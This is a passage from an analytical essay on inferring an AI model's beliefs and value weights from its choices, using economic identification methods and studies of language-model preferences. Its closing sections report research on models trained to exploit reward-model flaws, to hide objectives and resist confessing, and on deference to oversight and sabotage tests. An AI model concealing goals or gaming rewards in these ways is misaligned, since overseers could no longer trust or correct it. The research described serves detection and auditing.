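Sometimes researchers know what people want and can infer what they believe. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that professional tennis players want to win. In a service game, one player serves every point until either player has won at least four points and leads by two. The paper assigns the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The server can aim each serve to the receiver's left, right or body, and the best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

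The data came from the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced record of professional matches. The main analysis covered ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. The researchers estimated the true probabilities from what happened after each kind of serve, allowing for the score and the direction of recent serves. They also estimated the beliefs that would best explain the servers' choices. If the servers had rational expectations, the two sets of probabilities should match.

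A server who mixes directions optimally should have the same chance of winning with each, since otherwise the server could win more by using the better one more often. The researchers found that the chances differed for most pairings, so servers generally did not mix optimally. Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by always choosing the best direction, provided that Djokovic did not adapt. The researchers found similar gains in all of the more than 90 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they tested. They attribute the lost games mainly to mistaken beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, because the servers' choices were close to the best ones given the beliefs inferred for them.

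Those inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the researchers assume a server looks. If Andy Murray was planning for the whole game, his serves imply that he expected to win only 58% of his service games against Djokovic, when he won 72%. If he was thinking only about the current point, they imply that he expected to win 72%. Looking one point ahead gave the best fit for four of the ten pairings, looking only at the current serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. A purely statistical description fitted best for the other two. To infer the players' beliefs, the researchers therefore needed to know both the reward and how the players planned.

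Other economists have explained tennis players' lost points by their tastes. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same match records to study how much risk players take on a serve. A riskier serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Most players served more cautiously than was best for winning. Dupuy assumes they made no mistakes and concludes that they enjoy winning long rallies. The estimated taste for rallies was positive for 119 of 151 players and statistically significant for 76. Without this taste, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points, worth around $33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open.

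But a player who overestimated the risk of missing would also serve cautiously. As independent evidence for the taste, Dupuy notes that players often talk about enjoyment and spend about 90% of their practice time on rallies, although rallies might simply take more practice. The two studies examine different decisions, so both could be right. In each, the researchers had to decide in advance whether to attribute the lost points to beliefs or to tastes.

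For value hypotheses, knowing the payoffs would mean knowing the weights. If an auditor knew that a model's weights were equal, its 75/25 split would imply a credence of 0.75. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves a similar result for agents whose information is costly. Once researchers have identified the agents' utilities and the cost of information, they can also infer the agents' initial beliefs from their choices, even if those beliefs are wrong. A designer who writes the weights into an agent's program might know them. Nobody knows these weights for a trained model, and no rulebook specifies how much is at stake for it if animal suffering matters.

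### Asking people what they expect

Manski argues that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness.

Suppose the sum is $12, and the proposer thinks an offer of $c$ dollars has a $c/(12-c)$ chance of being accepted if it is $6 or less, and is certain to be accepted if it is more. A selfish proposer keeps $12-c$ if the responder accepts, so an offer of up to $6 has an expected value of $c$, and the best offer is $6. A proposer who cares equally about both players' payoffs would also offer $6. Manski combines two kinds of preference with three kinds of belief, and four of the six resulting proposers offer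 half. Researchers could tell some of these types apart by also asking proposers how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted.

Since the early 1990s, large surveys have asked people for the percentage chance of events in their own lives, and researchers have compared the answers with what happened. Some answers were informative. In one American study, people who died within two years had given themselves a 45% chance on average of living to 75, while those who survived had given themselves 65%. But people overestimated their risk of burglary. In a 1994 survey, men put the chance of a burglary in the next year at 16% on average and women at 17%, but only 5% of men and 3% of women in the following year's survey reported one.

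The burglary figures also show how assuming rational expectations can mislead. Suppose an economist infers how much men dread burglary from what they spend on locks, and assumes that they know the true risk. If the men act on a probability of 16% when the true risk is 5%, the economist will conclude that they dread burglary more than three times as much as they do.

Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, review how later researchers have combined survey answers about expectations with data on choices. Someone who saves little for retirement may be impatient or expect a generous state pension. If a survey asks how large a pension they expect, a researcher can estimate their patience with weaker assumptions. Koşar and O'Dea warn that the answers don't show how people's expectations would change under a new policy. Unless researchers also model how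 people form expectations, their predictions will assume that expectations stay the same.

In a 2017 review, Manski discusses researchers' doubts about whether people have well-defined probabilities and whether they report them accurately. He recommends measuring how people revise their expectations after a surprise.

An auditor can ask a model for its credence too. If it reports 0.6, its weights should be two to one. But economists can count burglaries and so discover that people overestimate the risk. No count will show whether a model's reports about value hypotheses are too high or too low, and a report from Model D would describe a doubt it doesn't have. The auditor could still follow Manski's advice and check whether the reports change as they should when the model receives evidence. A model that reported 0.6 and then received evidence favouring goal 2 by three to one should now report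 1/3. Passing this check would show that the model's reports were consistent, but a model that always overstated its odds on hypothesis 1 by the same factor would also pass.

### What asset prices reveal

Financial markets have the same ambiguity. A *state price* is what investors pay now for a dollar that arrives only if a particular state of the world occurs. It equals the probability of that state multiplied by how much an extra dollar would be worth to investors in that state, discounted for waiting. A dollar is usually worth more in a slump than in a boom, because people have less money then.

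Suppose the economy is in a boom. A dollar to be paid next year if the boom continues costs $0.81, and a dollar to be paid if there is a slump costs $0.18. Investors may think the chance of a slump is 10%, value a dollar twice as much in a slump, and discount next year by a factor of 0.9, since 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. Or they may value a dollar equally in both states, discount by 0.99, and think the chance of a slump is about 18%. Traders often use the 18%, which is called a *risk-neutral probability*, even if they don't believe it. It gives the right price for any contract that depends on these two states, because prices depend only on the product of the discount factor, the probability of each state, and the value of a dollar in it.

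Stephen Ross argued in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that we can recover investors' real probabilities from prices if we also know what the state prices would be starting from a slump. We can work these out from the prices of contracts that pay out on different dates. Suppose that, starting from a slump, a dollar to be paid if a boom follows costs $0.18, and a dollar to be paid if the slump continues costs $0.54. There are now four prices and four unknowns: the discount factor $\delta$, the relative value $m$ of a dollar in a slump, and the chance of a slump after each of the two states.

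Ross assumed that the value of a dollar depends only on the state in which it arrives. Dividing each price by the relative value of the dollar it buys then leaves a probability multiplied by $\delta$. The probabilities from each starting state add up to 1, so

$$0.81 + \frac{0.18}{m} = \delta, \qquad 0.18\,m + 0.54 = \delta$$

The only positive solution is $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$. The chance of a slump after a boom is therefore 0.18/(0.9 × 2), or 10%. Ross's theorem extends this calculation to any finite number of states, if the economy can eventually get from any state to any other.

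Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman replied in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) that the calculation usually recovers something other than the real probabilities. A slump may bring lasting bad news, which makes a dollar more valuable than it would be based on the current state alone. Suppose the real chance of a slump after a boom is only 5%, but the shock of entering one doubles the value of a dollar a second time. The price of a dollar paid in a slump is still 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 0.18. If a dollar is also worth about 5% less whenever a boom continues, the price of a dollar paid in a continued boom stays at 0.81. Ross's method would therefore still give a 10% chance of a slump.

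Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman show that the recovered probabilities include investors' adjustments for long-term risk. They equal investors' beliefs only if there are no lasting shocks that lead to such adjustments, and many standard models of asset prices include these shocks. This is a serious objection, because the prices fit equally well whether the recovered probabilities are investors' beliefs or beliefs adjusted for risk.

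Ross's method would not help an auditor even where his assumption holds. The method works because the economy moves between booms and slumps, so the same relative value of a dollar affects several prices. Which value hypothesis is true doesn't change over time. If only animal suffering matters this year, only animal suffering will matter next year, so the auditor has no second set of prices. Ross's investors also know which state they are in and are unsure only about the next one, whereas a model with moral doubts is unsure which hypothesis is true now.

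### Noise and the size of weights

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Economists usually describe this with a *logit* model, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on how much better it is compared with the amount of noise. For two options with a utility gap of $g$ and a noise level of $\sigma$,

$$\Pr(\text{choose the better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\sigma}}$$

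A gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives a choice rate of about 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with a noise level of 2. Choices therefore reveal only the ratio $g/\sigma$. Rawat and Rust point out that economists and machine-learning researchers use the same formula but explain the noise differently. Economists usually take it to be influences on the choice that the researcher can't see, while in inverse reinforcement learning it can be a preference for varied behaviour. Both explanations give the same choice rates.

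In the earlier choice between the laboratory and the clinic, Model A went to the laboratory 73% of the time because the gap and the noise level were both 0.25. If its effective weights and the noise were both twice as large, it would go there equally often. An auditor who doesn't know the noise level therefore can't tell how large the effective weights are, but can still identify the ratio between them if the noise is the same for all the choices.

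Comparing two models is harder. Suppose one model chooses the laboratory 73% of the time and another 88%. The second model may have twice the gap or half the noise. Anderson and colleagues could estimate the noise in their tennis players' choices because they had fixed the value of winning a game at 1. An auditor would likewise need a choice whose value to both models was already known, such as one with a constant prize.

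### Bounds on the credence

An auditor who can't determine the weights exactly may still be able to use data and assumptions to narrow them to a range. Economists call this *partial identification*. Manski gives an example from polling. If 60% of respondents say they are more likely to vote for Al Gore than for George W. Bush, each of them has between a 50% and a 100% chance of voting for Gore, and each of the others has between a 0% and a 50% chance. Gore's expected share of the vote is therefore between 30% and 80%.

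For the model that divides its hours 75/25, the credence in hypothesis 1 is

$$p = \frac{3}{3 + r}$$

If the auditor knows only that neither weight is more than twice the other, $r$ lies between 1/2 and 2, and the credence lies between 0.60 and 0.86.

| Assumption about the weights | Range of $r$ | Credence in hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither more than twice the other | 1/2 to 2 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
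| Neither more than ten times the other | 1/10 to 10 | 0.23 to 0.97 |
| No limit | any positive number | anything between 0 and 1 |

Watching the model for longer will not narrow these ranges, but the auditor can reach some conclusions without knowing the exact weight. For example, to show that the model thinks hypothesis 1 is more likely than not, the auditor only has to show that $r$ is below 3.

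The auditor can also combine limits from different sources. Suppose the weights are within a factor of two of each other, and the auditor trusts the model's reported credence enough to place the true one between 0.5 and 0.7. The limit on the credence alone implies that $r$ is between about 1.3 and 3, so more is at stake for the model under hypothesis 1. Adding the limit on the weights lowers the upper bound on $r$ to 2 and narrows the credence to between 0.60 and 0.70. However, if either limit is wrong, these narrower ranges may not contain the true values.

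### Predictions that don't need the split

Economists often want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, and they may not need to identify every belief and taste first. Rawat and Rust quote a 2021 paper in which Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend heavily on the assumptions used to identify a model, but that important classes of predictions do not. Researchers can therefore ask whether the prediction they want is identified, even if the model as a whole is not.

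An auditor can do the same. If a model maximises expected value, its effective weights are enough to predict how it will choose from a new menu or respond to evidence of known strength.

Other predictions do need the split. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants fewer people to smoke. If smokers know the risks but find it hard to stop, the government should make nicotine replacements easier to get. If they think only heavy smokers get cancer, it should inform them about the risks.

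A developer who wants a model to divide its hours evenly faces a similar choice. Suppose the developer retrains the model to have a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis and leaves its weights unchanged. The model will then split its hours $r$ to 1. If the developer knows only that $r$ lies between 1/2 and 2, the model could spend anywhere from 33 to 67 of its 100 hours on animal suffering.

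## Inferring beliefs and preferences from language models' choices

Researchers who study language models first have to check whether the models have beliefs and preferences, which economists usually take for granted in people. They have fitted utility functions to models' choices between outcomes, and degrees of belief to models' decisions about patients, games and experiments. Both kinds of description fit capable models fairly well, although the fitted preferences depend on how the question is asked and may not lead the model to work harder. The preference studies below measure effective weights, and the belief study measures credence in facts. None of them separates a model's credence in a value from the weight it gives that value, but an auditor could try to do so by combining their methods.

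### Utilities from forced choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders.

A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers fitted a *random-utility model*. It treats the utility of an outcome as a new draw from a bell curve each time the outcome comes up. If outcome $x$ has mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the probability of choosing it over $y$ is

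$$\Pr(\text{choose } x) = \Phi(g/s), \qquad g = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. Doubling the gap and both standard deviations gives 84% again, so the choices fix utilities only relative to the noise, as with the logit formula.

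The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models, whose preferences also formed cycles less often. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. Larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to supply the odds themselves. For example, they valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average of their utilities for the individual candidates.

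If a model has doubts about its values, its mean utilities reflect effective weights. Suppose the outcomes were no progress, one unit of progress on animal suffering, and one unit of progress on human illness. For Models A, B and D, the progress on animal suffering would raise mean utility three times as much as the progress on human illness. The lotteries would not distinguish the models either, because their odds are the probabilities of the outcomes, not of the value hypotheses.

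The variance measures choice noise, not doubt, since a model can have doubts about its values and still give the same answer every time.

Beliefs about facts can also affect the answers. The question describes each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model might interpret it as a choice between two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. In Jeffrey's decision theory, news that the agent fully expects has zero desirability, however good it is. A model that was sure global poverty would fall by 10% anyway might therefore prefer the kayak.

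### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to compare lives in different countries. For saving $N$ lives in country $X$, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and worked out how many lives in one country were worth one in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

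One possible explanation is that the model's choices favour some countries only slightly and depend little on the number of lives saved. Suppose $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States, and $a$ is 0.1 for both. Saving ten American lives instead of one adds 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23, which just offsets the difference, so the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. If $a$ were 1, the same difference in $b$ would give a rate of only about 1.26 to one. GPT-4o might have such a slight leaning that shows up only when it has to choose.

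It might also have learned in training to give the neutral answer to such questions, whatever it would otherwise choose. Offering a neutral answer alongside unequal numbers of lives could help distinguish these explanations, because a model that valued all lives equally would save ten Americans over one Japanese person.

An appendix to *Utility Engineering* examines order effects, another result of forced choice. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models answer this way when they are indifferent and have no neutral option. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50/50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict new choices much better. This is a good reply to the claim that order effects show the models have no preferences. But indifference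 does not explain GPT-4o's result about countries, because averaging would then have given a 50/50 split there too.

The two groups also disagree about how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages. They also added typing errors, reworded the questions, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the questions. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models, and either reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

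These results are compatible, since a model's preferences can be stable within one format but differ between formats. An auditor who compares a model's answers before and after some evidence should therefore keep the format the same, or the auditor could mistake an effect of the format for a change in belief.

### Changing the outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the same format but varied the outcomes. They built 100 "ladders", each with an original outcome from *Utility Engineering* in the middle, three versions with less of whatever makes it worth choosing, and three with more. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, using 16 model configurations.

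If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the alternative. A sequence of seven versions passed if the model never chose a better version over the alternative less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of sequences passed, even though the models picked the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

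Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of sequences and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini on 54.1%. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

A single different answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail their test, so ordinary noise can count as incoherence. But a flat sequence passes, so a model that rejected an outcome every time, however good the outcome became, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically significant upward trend, 58%. Across all configurations, 77% of sequences had such a trend. The models' choices respond to how good an outcome is, but less reliably than the near-absence of cycles in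 *Utility Engineering* suggests.

The pass rates were lowest for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. Moral doubt alone would not lower an expected-value maximiser's pass rate, because a change that improves an outcome under every hypothesis the model gives weight to raises the expected value whatever the model's credences are.

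Models' judgements about other people's preferences can be inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models questions such as how much a person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Because the questions were about someone else's preferences, the study doesn't measure the models' own credences or weights.

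*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen kinds of choice task to estimate models' social and environmental preferences. It also estimates two kinds of error: mistakes that become rarer as the difference between options grows, and occasional random answers. This can separate a model's effective weights from noise in its choices. But if the model has doubts about its values, each estimated preference is still the product of its credence in a value and the weight it gives that value.

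### Do the preferences motivate?

The running example assumes that a model devotes more work to a goal with a larger effective weight. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a similar assumption by offering models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. They first fitted utilities for seven models using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of new choices on average.

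The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness, if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the sponsor's offer.

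Across 8,400 pairs, the essay written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not distinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the judges were able to detect better work:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate |
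|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives, and so may be less of a safety concern than they seem. But an expected-value maximiser's effort should depend on the value of the outcome multiplied by how much it thinks its effort raises the outcome's probability. A model that thought the sponsor was fictional would work equally hard for either outcome, even if it cared a great deal which one happened. The experiment therefore also measures a product, and the null result does not show which factor is close to zero.

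The models' work got worse when the rewards were harmful, which is some evidence that they did not simply ignore the sponsor. However, training may have taught them to perform poorly on anything connected with harm, whether or not they expect real consequences. Asking the models how likely they thought the sponsor was to deliver the rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

A model's preferences may predict its other choices better than they predict its effort. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor who wants to know how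 a model will divide its hours should therefore measure its effective weights from decisions about hours rather than from questions about unrelated things.

### Beliefs inferred from decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

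- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

For every case they asked for 16 answers. Three were judgements of probability, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

Their statistical model assumes that a number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers. The probability that the language model reports varies randomly around $z$, and its chance of saying yes to decision $j$ is given by

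$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The researchers estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the answers together.

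Twelve of the decisions tested whether the models followed stated payoffs and rules. The same rule came in three forms:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Assume that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Consider a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one if not.

An expected-value maximiser should switch from no to yes at 20% in each case. Three similar sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the stated thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models followed them less closely, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

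The study measures credence in facts, and the researchers supply the weights by stating the payoffs. Even so, decisions about costs and bets alone would not have determined the credences. Suppose a model's real odds of disease are always twice the odds it reports, but it treats a missed case as only half as costly as the researchers say. When it reports a probability of 20%, or odds of 1/4, its real odds are 1/2. If the stated cost ratio is four, it acts on a ratio of two. The doubling and halving cancel (1/2 × 2 = 1/4 × 4), so it would make the same decisions about costs as a model that reported its real odds and accepted the stated costs.

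Smolin and Wilder rule this out by assuming that the reported probabilities are right on average. The decisions with an explicit probability threshold somewhat support this assumption because they do not mention costs. If the reports were off in that way and the model applied the threshold to its real credence, it would switch at a reported probability of only about 11%. But it might apply the threshold to the number it reports. For kidney disease, researchers can also compare the reported probabilities with how many patients turn out to be ill, but they cannot make this kind of check for value hypotheses.

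A model's credence may also change between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. An auditor who measures how a model divides hours in one conversation and how it responds to stated odds in another might therefore be combining two different credences.

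### Changing a model's moral choices

An argument that changes a model's moral choices may have changed a credence, a weight or only the way the model approaches the question. Khan and colleagues found that models can change their answers without new evidence. In a simulated hiring task, models rated cover letters that expressed different cultural values. When they were asked to give reasons first, their ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. A persuasion experiment therefore needs a control group in which the model writes just as much reasoning but reads a text unrelated to the moral question.

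Retraining can change moral choices too. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that the model's effective weights changed, but not whether training changed its credences, its weights or both.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. This is what we would expect if larger models are settled about their values, as Model D is, but A and B could also dislike a reversal if they thought it came from manipulation or faulty retraining. If the description said that good evidence caused the reversal, A and B should have no reason to object, while D would still expect its future self to make worse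 choices by its present values.

### An experiment to separate credence from weight

A small experiment could combine these methods with the stipulated odds from earlier. The auditor offers the model a choice between one unit of progress on animal suffering and $m$ units on human illness, and varies $m$ to find where the model switches. Models A, B and D switch at $m = 3$.

1. The model writes down its thoughts about which goal is worth pursuing. Every later question starts from a copy of this text, so that all the answers come from the same line of reasoning.
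2. The auditor finds the switching point when the model uses its own credences.
3. The auditor tells the model to suppose that each hypothesis has a 50% chance of being correct, and finds the switching point again. Other copies receive odds of 25/75 and 75/25.
4. Some copies read that the panel of experts has named human illness, and others read an irrelevant text of the same length. The auditor then repeats steps 2 and 3, making clear that the stated odds already take the verdict into account.
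5. The auditor asks how much progress the model would give up to see a verdict before it chooses.

The model's odds on hypothesis 1 are the switching point from step 2 divided by the switching point for even stated odds, as in the earlier calculation with hours. The table shows what each model should do.

| | Own credences | Told 50/50 | Own credences, after verdict | Told 50/50, after verdict | Pays for a verdict |
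|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Model A, treating the odds as evidence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Model D | 3 | 1 or 3 | 3 | 1 or 3 | no |

Model D's answer to the stated odds depends on whether it plays along with a supposition it rejects.

The auditor could easily tell Model A from Model B with a few hundred answers per switching point. Suppose the chance of choosing animal suffering follows a logit curve in $\ln m$, with a noise level of 0.5. With 400 answers near each switching point, the standard error of the switching point's logarithm is about $2 \times 0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. A model's log-odds are the difference between two such estimates, so their standard error is about 0.07. This is much smaller than the gap between Model A's log-odds, $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and Model B's, which are 0.

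Differences in wording are likely to be a bigger problem. The auditor could use nine values of $m$, ten wordings, both orders of the options and ten answers to each question, which makes 1,800 answers per condition. Steps 2 to 4 have twelve conditions, counting the three situations (no added text, the verdict and the irrelevant text), so the total is 21,600 answers, about a twentieth of what Ajayi and colleagues collected for each model. The auditor should calculate a separate credence for each wording. If the results ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, the auditor could learn little about the model from their average. The same would be true if the three sets of stated odds gave different credences.

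The auditor should first try the method where the answers are known. Smolin and Wilder's kidney cases would suit this because the model reports a probability and the researchers choose the costs. An analyst who sees neither could try to recover both from the model's decisions. Success would show that the method can work for facts, but not that a model can set aside its own moral views as easily as its opinion about a patient, so the checks in step 4 would still be necessary.

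Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model may rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it prefers. In the final stage, the auditor could therefore have the model actually carry out the tasks it chooses at a few values of $m$, and check whether it still switches at the same point.

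## Auditing a model's goals with reports and internal evidence

Auditors can also question a language model directly or examine its internal activity. So far they have mostly used these methods to find out which goals a model has. That is difficult, and it doesn't show how much of a goal's influence comes from credence and how much from weight.

### What an audit looks for

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model (a program that scores answers) used to train it, and further training taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One tool from that work makes a model write the user's next message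 instead of its own reply, because it may reveal there what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator to audit 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, learned from either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. Further training taught it not to confess. The investigator questioned each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

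With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. A tool that used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue raised this to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped with some versions of the model but did worse than the best conversational tools. For the hardest versions, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

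In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to the running example, the model cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. The investigator identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs by conversation alone. But "cares strongly about animal welfare" would also correctly describe Models A, B and D, so an investigator could get a perfect score without knowing whether the model has any doubts.

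A benchmark of this kind could test for the difference. Sample conversations showing how A, B and D divide their hours would be identical, so researchers would have to train the models on documents instead. One set could describe a model that thinks reducing animal suffering is probably the right goal. Another could describe a model that is evenly split on whether it is the right goal but thinks more is at stake if it is. A third could describe a model with no doubts. The investigator would then have to identify which set each model was trained on. The main risk is that a model might learn to describe itself as unsure without being unsure, so the researchers should also check how it responds to evidence and stipulated odds.

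### Deference from doubt or from weight

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written constitution, which it published in January 2026. Under the constitution, a model whose aims conflict should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

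That reason is based on credence. A model could accept it and defer to people because it doubts its own values. It could also learn to value oversight for its own sake, or learn to repeat the reason without being motivated by it.

Suppose a model must decide whether to let people overrule its plan. Deferring prevents a loss if the model's values are mistaken and causes one if they are sound. The table shows each effect multiplied by its probability, plus any value the model places on oversight itself.

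| | Credence that its values are mistaken | Loss prevented if mistaken | Cost if sound | Value of oversight itself | Total for deferring | Total against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, high stakes | 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Serious doubt, lower stakes | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| No doubt, values oversight | 0 | – | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

All three models defer, and would give up the same amount to do so. If an auditor showed them a trustworthy review that supported their values by three to one, the totals for the first two would become proportional to 1.8 and 2.4. Both would stop deferring, while the third would still defer. As in the test with the panel of experts, the evidence shows whether a model has doubt but does not separate the size of that doubt from the stakes.

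The constitution ties the priority of oversight to the current phase, which makes even this test harder to interpret. A model that valued oversight only during that phase might take the favourable review as a sign that the phase was over, and stop deferring even though it had never doubted its values.

Good behaviour in an ordinary safety test is also consistent with all three rows. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed sabotage. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.) The models might have held back because they doubted their own judgement, because they valued oversight, or because they had no goal that sabotage would serve.

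As in the off-switch game, a model that defers only because of doubt will have less reason to defer as its doubts shrink. A developer who wants lasting deference would therefore need to know that the model resembles the third row.

### Training a model to report its goals

Auditors can ask a model for its reasons, but the model might lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more candid by training it on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully told the user whether the answer was correct.

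They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective and strict instructions not to disclose it. In one task, the model booked travel for conference visitors but had to choose American Airlines even when other flights were much cheaper. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and what it was.

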